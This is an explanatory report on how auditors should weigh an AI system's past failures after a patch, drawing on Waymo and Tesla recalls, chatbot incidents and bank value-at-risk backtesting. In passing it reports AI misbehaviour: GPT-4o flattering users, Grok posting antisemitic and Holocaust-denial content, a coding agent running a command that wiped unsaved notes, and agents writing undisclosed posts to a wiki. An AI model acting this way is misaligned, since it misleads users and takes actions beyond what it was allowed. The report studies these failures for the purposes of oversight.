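# Auditing deployed AI systems after incident-driven patches

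## What does a past failure still show once an AI system has been patched?

Auditors of an AI system, who usually did not build it, examine whether it behaves as its developer says it does. They test the system, read its documentation and look at how it has behaved in use. When the developer changes a system after a failure, the auditor has good evidence about the old version, which nobody runs any more, and much less about the new one. How much the older evidence still counts depends on what failed and which parts of the system the developer changed.

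### Incidents, patches and versions

An incident is a failure of a deployed or tested AI system that caused harm or broke a limit set by the developer or a regulator. Definitions differ on whether an incident must cause harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses and note that no definition was generally agreed as of July 2025. The wider definition suits an auditor better, because whether anyone is harmed often depends on luck, and the system broke its limit either way. Wei and Heim also distinguish an incident, which is an event, from a flaw, which is a condition of the system that can lead to one. The incident remains part of the system's history even after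 the developer removes the flaw.

A patch is any change made in response to an incident, whether to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), instructions, filters, tools or permitted uses. A patch history is the dated record of a system's incidents, their causes, the patches and what happened afterwards.

Each patch to an AI system produces a new version. In ordinary software, a security finding applies to a fixed version, such as a numbered release that anyone can download and check. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the public name of a hosted AI model instead leads to a service that the provider assembles at each request. Its parts include the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), search components, misuse filters, settings and serving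 software. Providers change these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name, and two users may reach different configurations under one name on the same day. A version is therefore one complete configuration, whatever its name. Ristea and Mavroudis tried to track versions through the most detailed label available, a fingerprint that OpenAI attaches to responses, collecting 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names led to a configuration stable enough to track, including those with a date that is supposed to mark a fixed release.

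The evidential weight of a past failure is how much it should change an auditor's estimate of how the patched version will behave. The same failure can have a lot of weight for some questions about the patched version and none for others.

### What each kind of patch changes

Retraining changes a model's weights, often using examples that resemble the failure, but it may leave the system prompt, tools, filters and the tests that missed the failure unchanged. Because the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, further training can also disturb things that worked. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI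 responded by rolling back to an earlier version. Rollbacks are unusual among patches because earlier evidence about that version, good and bad, applies again.

Changing the system prompt is quick but leaves the weights alone. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night, the day before it began the rollback. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation that an update had brought outdated instructions back into use. Experiments traced the behaviour to particular lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI removed the outdated code and published the new prompt. Its explanation mentions no change to the weights, and a model that reacted so strongly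 to a few lines of instruction might react the same way to similar text from a user. That month xAI also edited a prompt to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before it answered. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported the company's statement that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI did not consider the prompt edit a complete fix.

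A filter blocks bad output that matches what it looks for, but the model still produces that output. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one person's AI coding agents, gives an example. An agent put a long dash in a cover letter although its instructions forbade them, so the author added an automatic check that rejects any letter containing one. The agent may well still put long dashes in its drafts.

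Changes to tools or permissions limit what the system can do. An agent in the same case study ran a command that wiped unsaved notes, and the author installed a small program that inspects commands before they run and blocks that one. The program doesn't remove whatever led the agent to choose the command, and there are still other ways to delete a file. This kind of patch protects users only while the barrier stays in place. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine whose software errors injured and killed patients. A related machine, the Therac-20, contained one of the same errors, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

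Finally, a developer or regulator can narrow the permitted use. On November 11, 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A restriction like this prevents a repeat on freeways but doesn't change the driving software. City streets have construction zones too, and the freeway incidents keep most of their value as evidence of how the cars would drive there.

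### Two simple policies

The simplest way to deal with past failures is to adopt a fixed rule. Bank supervisors count the days on which a bank lost more than its risk model forecast, and they had to decide how to treat past failures long before AI developers did.

One possible rule is to treat the patched system as a new product, so that earlier failures no longer count against it. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) reports this proposal from discussions about nuclear reactor shutdown software. If the software failed during its acceptance test, the engineers would remove the fault, treat the program "as if it were completely novel" and run the full test again. Because a repair can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, the safest course seemed to be to assume complete ignorance, which also meant giving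 no credit for the clean running before the failure. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents. When the supplier of the underlying language model releases a new version, the operator must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline of normal behaviour and validate the agent again.

The best argument for resetting the failure count after a patch is that the count then describes the system people actually use. A reset also encourages repair, because developers have less reason to spend money on removing the cause of a failure if they can never clear it from the count.

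Under the opposite rule, every failure counts against the developer permanently. The argument for this is that the same organisation made both versions with much the same methods. Littlewood and Wright argue that an early failure may be a sign of poor production practices or an overly complex system, and removing one fault fixes neither. Even if the developer scrapped the software and started again, they say, the first failure would lower expectations of the same team's second attempt, and might also show that the problem is hard. They also object to the reset because a system that keeps retaking the same test will eventually pass by chance, even if nobody repairs anything.

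Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force requirement that contractors for space systems keep a record of failures and corrective actions, including those from other systems with similar hardware, and update it throughout the system's life. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a procedure for updating personal AI assistants, is stricter about one type of failure. If testers confirm that an assistant disclosed information without authorisation, the update cannot go into use, even after a repair.

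Both policies also distort behaviour. A reset lets a developer clear its record with a trivial change and a new version number. The developer that looks hardest for failures and reports them most fully has the worst record under a permanent count. Wei and Heim found a similar tension in other industries' incident reporting systems, where the threat of penalties can discourage reports that everyone would learn from.

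### Three things a failure is evidence about

Discarding a failure after a patch and counting it permanently are both mistakes, because each treats the failure as a single piece of evidence that counts either in full or not at all. Suppose a school canteen plans its menus with an AI assistant, and the assistant gives a pupil with a peanut allergy a stew whose recipe lists "groundnuts", another word for peanuts. The cook notices in time. The company that sells the assistant adds a rule linking the two words, and the rule works perfectly.

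The failure showed that the assistant did not link "groundnuts" to "peanuts". The patch fixed that defect, so the failure is no longer evidence of it. But the failure still suggests that the assistant may miss other less familiar names for allergens, such as tahini (sesame) or semolina (wheat), and the new rule does not protect a child who cannot eat wheat. It is also evidence about the company's ability to find defects before release, because nobody there had tried recipes with unusual ingredient names. If the same people check next month's feature for food storage times in the same way, the canteen has some reason to worry about that feature too.

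A perfect patch removes only the specific defect. The company could also go through every allergen and its alternative names, or change how it tests, and each of these would make the past failure count for less. The IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, recommends part of this, namely testing the revised system for the known harm and then looking for related errors.

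A past failure is stronger evidence of similar failures the more their causes overlap. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example from automated driving in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*. After a fatal crash in 2023 involving a parked fire truck with its lights on, they found no reports of further fire truck crashes and infer that the developer had patched that scenario. This is weak evidence of a patch, since crashes into fire trucks are rare anyway. In 2025 the same driving system failed in a similar way with a parked school bus. They attribute both failures to not yielding to public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby. Their general argument does not depend on the inference about the patch. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that repairing a group of related failures together takes fewer rounds of repair than fixing each as it appears,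 even when the broader repair is harder. The advantage shrinks when the failures have little in common, and by the same reasoning one failure is then weaker evidence of another.

According to Leveson and Turner, the Therac-25 gave patients at least six massive overdoses from mid-1985 to early 1987, and repairing each software flaw as it came to light did not make the machine safe. They attribute this to underlying causes, including the way the manufacturer developed its software.

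OpenAI's flattering update gives clearer evidence about a developer's checks. Before the release, the company's standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the model, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it went ahead with the release. The rollback removed the behaviour in about a day but left the review process as it was. OpenAI then announced separate changes to that process, including tests for flattery and a commitment to block releases over behaviour problems. Outsiders can learn whether those changes worked only from later releases. There is also some evidence in the company's favour, since it noticed the problem within days and explained it at length.

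### Why a quiet fix is worse for outsiders

Outsiders often do not know that a patch took place. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified responses to AI incidents using 9,705 entries from three public databases. It cautions that engineering fixes and retraining mostly happen out of public view, and that a reported response does not prove that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

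Suppose an auditor sees a failure in March and cannot reproduce it in June. If the developer has announced a fix, with its date and the part it changed, she knows what to test. She can try related cases and add the episode to what she knows about the developer. If the fix was unannounced, she cannot tell whether the developer repaired the cause, a filter now hides the failure, her account reaches a different configuration, or the failure is rare. People who relied on the old version are even worse off. In the canteen example, other schools would have no reason to recheck the menus they had already printed.

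Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what happened, usually by luck. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. When it then edited the system prompt, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) could compare the old and new texts only because someone outside the company had extracted and saved both. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

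Companies have a reasonable argument for withholding some details of a patch. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks, and a full account of a fix can show attackers how to exploit systems that lack it. But an announcement can leave out the method of attack and still give the date, the part that changed and the incident that prompted the change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that every incident report include the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group failures of the same system and reconstruct them. People outside the company need at least these details to begin assessing the failure.

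How much should a retired version's failure change what regulators, auditors and developers expect of its replacement, and what records do they need to keep to judge this?

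## Do fixes to deployed AI systems hold?

In the few cases where outsiders can follow an AI system after a patch, the same failure or a similar one has usually come back at least once. It is much harder to tell whether the failure became less common, because developers rarely publish how often the system faced the situation in which it had failed.

The fullest public record of whether a fix held concerns how robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, behave around school buses. This record exists largely because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can follow up on repairs. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall, which for software usually means an over-the-air update. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open an investigation called a recall query. A query is not a finding against the manufacturer, but it can lead NHTSA to demand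 another recall.

### Waymo's school bus fix

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus while its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident, which the agency knew from a media report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

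The Atlanta news prompted the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing. In its November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the school year began in August, about 1.5 a week.

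Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature in its software keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed an update that gave waiting priority over clearing the road. It also made other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

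At that point Waymo had not filed a recall. On November 24 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall for it. Waymo filed recall 25E084 on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so the recall involved no new repairs. It put the cause, the software releases and the date of the fix on the public record, so anyone can now check what happened afterwards. Waymo said at the time that it believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

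### What happened after November 17

The Austin district complained that five of the 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles came after November 5, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. These five are poor evidence about whether the fix worked, because some or all of the cars may have been running the old software. Waymo was still installing the fix, and the last of the 19 violations took place on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five violations do show that Waymo's assurance came too early.

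The later incidents are more serious for Waymo. A car passed an Austin school bus on December 1, and the district told Fox Business that the changes had not resolved the problem (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). More violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12 brought the district's total to 24 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which recommends changes but does not regulate, began an investigation in January. It noted another incident on January 14 and later added one from March 25 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

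On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the agency's opening document, quotes its main finding that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

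### Why "a majority" is hard to interpret

The periods before and after the fix are very different in length, and Waymo's fleet drove far more in the second, so NHTSA's finding doesn't prove that the fix did nothing.

The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, or about 18 million miles at two million miles a week. NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks after the replacement was finished. Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026 and 6 million by late November, according to the research company FutureSearch. At a rough average of 3.9 million miles a week, they would have driven 195 million miles in those 50 weeks, about eleven times as many as before the fix.

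Suppose the old software caused one incident per million miles and the fix prevented 85% of them. There would have been 18 incidents before the fix and about 29 after it, so 62% would have come after the fix. If the fix had prevented none, about 92% would have come after it. Both figures are "a majority", and NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so the public cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

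Even the exact share would not settle the question, because scrutiny had also increased. In October 2025 NHTSA knew of one incident. On December 3 it formally demanded that Waymo provide every complaint, field report and citation about passing school buses from the previous three years (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Investigators and school districts were by then watching for the behaviour, so an incident in January 2026 was more likely to be counted than an identical one the previous summer.

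Unlike NHTSA's count, the public figures from Austin include more violations before the fix was complete (19) than after it (seven known). This may mean that most of the later incidents in NHTSA's count came from other cities or from Waymo's own reports. The lower number after the fix does not show that it worked in Austin. Between November 18 and January 14, the district recorded six violations in roughly five weeks of school, excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

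Miles are also a crude measure, since most of them involve no school bus. A more useful measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car drove past. In December, NHTSA requested the data it would need to calculate this, including the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version involved in every incident, and the versions before and after every relevant change. The public has only a rough estimate of the number of encounters, which Waymo put at thousands a week (Education Week, 2026).

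Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers by January, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny part of the problem. A police official for the district answered that about 98% of drivers who got one violation in the first semester did not get a second, while Waymo kept getting them. His point has some force, because every Waymo runs much the same software and the company should be able to correct them all at once. But a fleet that drives around the city all day meets far more school buses than one commuter does, and neither side's figures account for that.

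Waymo's claim about citations is useful evidence for the company. Its mileage grew between March and November, and Austin's buses carry cameras that catch violations automatically. If the cars had still been passing buses there at the previous autumn's rate, citations should have followed. But the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and an incident may not lead to a citation, as with the first one Waymo traced to the defect. Waymo had also kept changing its software, so a clean record since March would support its later versions without showing that the November fix had been enough.

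### The fix may have worked on the cause it was meant for

One of the later incidents shows how a failure can continue even when a patch works. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo with nobody inside stopped correctly on January 12, 2026, for an Austin school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who helps the cars in unclear situations, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

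In this account, the immediate cause was that the software needed a person's answer, the person gave a wrong one, and the software acted on it. Nothing in it suggests that the software had classified the car as blocking the bus, which was the defect Waymo had recalled. Waymo could truthfully say that it had removed the defect described in its filing, but for the children at the bus stop the failure was the same.

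There were signs before the fix that the recalled defect was not the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between September 25 and November 14, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then. Some of the other seven may not have reached Waymo in time for its filing. But if even a few had another cause, a perfect repair of the recalled defect would not have prevented more like them. Counting only repeats of that defect could therefore make Waymo's fix look completely successful, so an auditor should first count failures by what the system did, whatever the developer believes caused them, and then sort them by cause.

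### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA had used a recall query for driving software before. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars (recall 23V-838), nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA had found that Tesla's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and it linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla's remedy was an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

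In April 2024, about four months later, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009. In its opening document, the agency cited crashes of cars that had received the update and the results of its own first tests of such cars. In a letter to Tesla the following month, it counted 20 such crashes. The agency also objected to the remedy because owners had to opt in to part of it and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problem but had not included them in the recall.

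Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update helped, for the same reasons as in Waymo's case. NHTSA's objection to the opt-in is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a crash count. Drivers who switch off part of a safety measure lose the protection of that part, and they may well be the ones who most need it. An auditor can find this kind of weakness on the day a patch comes out. NHTSA could also run its tests without waiting for more crashes.

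### Two chatbots

Chatbot developers have mostly reported on their own fixes. OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 held in the narrow sense that it removed the sudden excess of flattery the update had caused.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also flattered people, though less than the one it withdrew. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from a test with prompts designed to draw out flattery. GPT-5 gave flattering answers less than 6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the GPT-4o it replaced. These figures don't cover the withdrawn version, so they don't measure the rollback's effect. They suggest that the rollback ended one bad episode, but that reducing the broader tendency took a new model. Days after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users found it cold, and said that its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. A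 few months earlier, it had no such test to run before a release. This is modest evidence that the company's process improved, although OpenAI designed and scored the test itself.

xAI's Grok failed in a new way after its developer announced fixes. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler, which xAI traced to outdated instructions that stayed active for 16 hours. By that account, the second failure was not caused by an unauthorised prompt change, which the May measures were meant to prevent. But those measures also included monitoring, which should have caught the bad output sooner,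 whatever its cause.

In November 2025, four months after xAI's repairs, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation. That month Grok also said Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, although xAI had changed its instructions in July to stop it from consulting Musk's opinions. Musk said that users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. xAI had released newer models by then, and outsiders cannot tell whether these failures had the same cause as the earlier ones. The failures still suggest that the July changes fixed only the particular instructions involved.

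### Fixes that seem to have held

Another Waymo fix appears to have held better. In November 2024 the company updated software that had sometimes let its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers, and in May 2025 it recalled the roughly 1,200 cars affected. NHTSA, which had been investigating such collisions since May 2024, closed the case in July 2025 after reviewing Waymo's recalls and data. The closure is some evidence that the fix held, because the agency can open a recall query when it suspects that a remedy has failed, as it did over school buses. A published rate of collisions before and after the update would be stronger evidence.

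This fix may have fared better because a gate is a solid object that a car should never hit, and engineers can reproduce a collision with one in simulation. There are more ways to get a school bus stop wrong, because whether to wait depends on signals, the intentions of others and sometimes a remote worker's answer. The same may be true of freeway construction zones. Waymo updated its software for them in June 2026, and Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reported the state's ban that November. A few cases from one company cannot establish a pattern, but they give auditors a reason to expect more from a patch when the failure has one clear cause that engineers can reproduce.

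### How far these cases can be generalised

Nearly all of these few cases are known because something went wrong again. NHTSA opens a recall query when it already doubts a remedy. Reporters return to a chatbot when it says something outrageous and rarely write about it otherwise. Developers presumably make many small fixes that work and that outsiders never hear about. The cases therefore cannot show what share of AI patches fail, and treating them as a representative sample would overstate the failure rate.

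A developer's announcement of a fix, even a sincere one with a date and a plausible cause, is not enough to treat the earlier failure as resolved. Waymo described its defect unusually precisely and installed the update on every affected car, but its cars still passed more stopped school buses.

Estimating how often fixes hold would require a list of patches compiled before their outcomes were known and, for each patch, a count of the times the system later faced the situation in which it had failed. NHTSA has asked Waymo for that count. The chatbot developers have the logs needed to calculate it for their systems.

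## How do bank supervisors count a risk model's failures?

Bank supervisors know how many times a risk model could have failed, a figure that is missing for most patched AI systems. A bank's model produces a forecast every trading day, and a day later the bank knows whether its losses stayed within the forecast. Supervisors count the days in the past year when losses exceeded the forecast, and they require more capital from a bank with a high count. Each failure drops out of the count after a year, so the rule falls between counting failures permanently and resetting the count after every patch.

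### Value-at-risk and backtesting

Regulators require banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses when prices move. They allow some banks to calculate the amount with their own models, which estimate value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the bank should exceed on only a stated share of days. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) gives the example of a bank with a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million. If the model is accurate, the bank will lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR puts no limit on how much more it may lose on those days.

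The 1% VaR is the first percentile of the next day's possible profits and losses, with the sign reversed so that a loss becomes a positive number. Supervisors also call it a 99% VaR, because the bank's result should be better than that loss on 99% of days. The model's coverage is the share of days on which the result is actually better.

A bank has a reason to understate its VaR, because a lower figure reduces the capital it must hold. Supervisors guard against this with backtesting, which compares past forecasts with actual results. The bank records its VaR at the end of one day and its profit or loss at the end of the next. If the loss is larger than the VaR, the day counts as an exception.

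The comparison is difficult because VaR assumes that the bank keeps its overnight positions, while its actual results also include fees and trading during the day. A loss on the day's trading can cause an exception even if the model was right, and fee income can hide a real error. The first international rule, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), therefore urged banks to develop two comparisons, one with their actual results and one with the results they would have had if their positions had stayed the same. The Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into binding rules.

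### The 1996 rule

Once a quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the most recent twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% VaR produces 2.5 exceptions in that time on average, but luck can push the number up or down. If exceptions on different days are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k of them:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For k = 0 the formula reduces to 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, so even an accurate model will usually have at least one exception in a year. For five exceptions it gives 6.7%. Replacing 0.01 and 0.99 with, for example, 0.03 and 0.97 gives the probabilities for a worse model.

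The Committee used these probabilities to divide the possible counts into a green, a yellow and a red zone. The yellow zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. The chance of four or fewer exceptions is 89.22% and of five or fewer is 95.88%, so the yellow zone starts at five. The red zone starts at ten, by the same rule with a threshold of 99.99%. Supervisors can use the same two percentages to work out the boundaries for samples larger or smaller than 250 days.

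The count affects the bank's capital through a multiplier. Under the 1996 rule, as Campbell describes it, the bank held the larger of its latest ten-day VaR and the multiplier times its average ten-day VaR over the previous 60 trading days. It also held an amount for credit risk. If the average ten-day VaR is $30 million, the multiplied figure is $90 million in the green zone, $102 million with five exceptions and $120 million in the red zone. Backtesting uses one-day VaR instead, because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

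The table below gives the 1996 multipliers and those in the current version of the rule, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which calls the yellow zone amber. The last two columns follow from the Committee's probabilities.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier | Chance of at least this many if coverage is 99% | Chance of at least this many if coverage is 97% |
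|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | | |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The Committee chose the multiplier increases mainly to correct the VaR. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a VaR meant to cover 99% of days covers only 98%. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times as large as a 98% VaR. Raising the multiplier from 3.00 to 3.40 roughly makes up the difference. The Committee noted that the correction might have to be larger if extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution, as they often are.

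The increases also remove most of the capital saving from understating risk. Under the same assumption, a bank whose model has 97% coverage reports a VaR about 19% too low. Its most likely count is seven or eight exceptions, which raises the multiplier by 22% to 25% and returns its capital requirement to about what it would be with an accurate model. If the bank is lucky and has four or fewer exceptions that year, it keeps the saving.

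### Why there are three zones

A simpler rule would set a single cut-off and reject every model that reached it. Supervisors could then reject an accurate model that had bad luck or accept an inaccurate one that had good luck. With a cut-off of five exceptions, they would reject an accurate model 10.8% of the time and accept a model with 97% coverage 12.8% of the time. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept the model with 97% coverage 77.9% of the time. With a cut-off of seven, they would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but still accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage.

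If a VaR model meant to cover 99% of outcomes covers only 97%, losses exceed its VaR three times as often as they should. For normally distributed results, a 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and a 97% VaR is 1.88, so the correct VaR is nearly 25% higher than the model's.

The Committee rejected a single cut-off because none makes both errors unlikely for all the inaccurate models that supervisors care about. With three zones, the response can depend on how strong the evidence is. Five exceptions are only about 1.6 times as likely from a model with 97% coverage (10.9%) as from an accurate one (6.7%), so a supervisor who had good reasons to trust the model should not change her mind much. Nine exceptions are more than a hundred times as likely from the worse model, so only very strong prior evidence could outweigh them.

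Barclays had five exceptions in 2025, which kept its model in the amber zone, according to a headline that Risk.net ran beside *Nine US banks could be caught by Fed’s revised market risk rule*. By the Committee's figures, about one accurate model in nine has five or more exceptions in a given year. Over five separate years, an accurate model has a more than 40% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. Barclays' count is a reason to look more closely at its model, but on its own it is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

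The green zone is also weaker evidence of accuracy than the Committee suggested. A model with 98% coverage, whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should, falls in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The Committee wrote that accepting models in this zone carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate one, which is fair for models with 97% coverage or worse.

### Size and clustering

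The main technical criticism of the rule is that it counts exceptions but ignores their size and timing. If the VaR is $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one exception. Four exceptions on consecutive days leave a bank in the green zone, while eight spread over the year raise its multiplier to 3.75. Campbell argues that the four in a row may be more worrying, because they suggest that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become more dangerous, and because a bank may find it harder to recover from several large losses close together.

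Clustering also affects the probabilities on which the zones are based. An accurate model adjusts to changing markets, so an exception one day should not make another more likely the next, and the 10.8% chance of wrongly rejecting the model holds. The figures for inaccurate models also assume independent exceptions, which is doubtful. A model that reacts slowly may have a cluster of exceptions in one year and none in the next, and a supervisor who looks only at the second year will judge it accurate. Failures of AI systems can cluster for a similar reason, as Waymo's school bus violations did after one faulty software release.

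Statisticians have developed more formal tests. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed one that asks whether the overall rate of exceptions is right. For x exceptions in T days, with q = x/T and a claimed rate p, the test calculates

LR = 2 × [(T − x) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + x × ln(q/p)]

The result is zero when the observed rate equals the claimed one and grows with the difference between them. By convention, statisticians reject the model when the result is above 3.84, which happens about 5% of the time even if the model is accurate. For a 1% VaR over 250 days, five exceptions give about 1.96 and ten give 12.95. The Basel rule starts raising capital at five exceptions, before statisticians would reject the model on this test.

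Kupiec's test measures the strength of the evidence for a record of any length, and it can also flag a model with too few exceptions, whose VaR is too cautious. But it uses the same count as the Basel rule, so it doesn't account for the size or clustering of exceptions. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that, with one year of data, the test detects a bank reporting a 3% VaR as its 1% VaR only 65% of the time. Waiting for a second year of data raises this to about 90%.

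In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998), Christoffersen objected that most earlier work tested only the overall rate. His test for clustering compares the share of exceptions on days that follow an exception with the share on other days. With an accurate model, the two shares should be about equal. In Campbell's example, losses exceed a 5% VaR on 20% of days after an exception and on 4.2% of other days. The overall rate is still 5%, so a count shows nothing unusual. With a year of data, Christoffersen's test detects the problem 56% of the time. A combined version detects it 50% of the time because it also tests the overall rate, which is correct in this example.

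This kind of test compares only consecutive days, so it would miss a pattern in which one exception makes another more likely a week later but not the next day. A later test by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier uses the time between exceptions instead. In one comparison, it detected an inaccurate model 46% of the time, against 28% for the test of consecutive days.

Supervisors could also measure how far each loss exceeded the VaR. Campbell describes a proposal that scores each exception as one plus the square of the excess, so one loss far above the VaR adds much more to the total than several just above it. But to decide whether the total is too high, the supervisor has to assume how profits and losses are distributed. A high total could then mean that either the bank's model or the supervisor's assumption is wrong. Counting exceptions needs no such assumption, which is one reason the Committee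 gave for choosing it.

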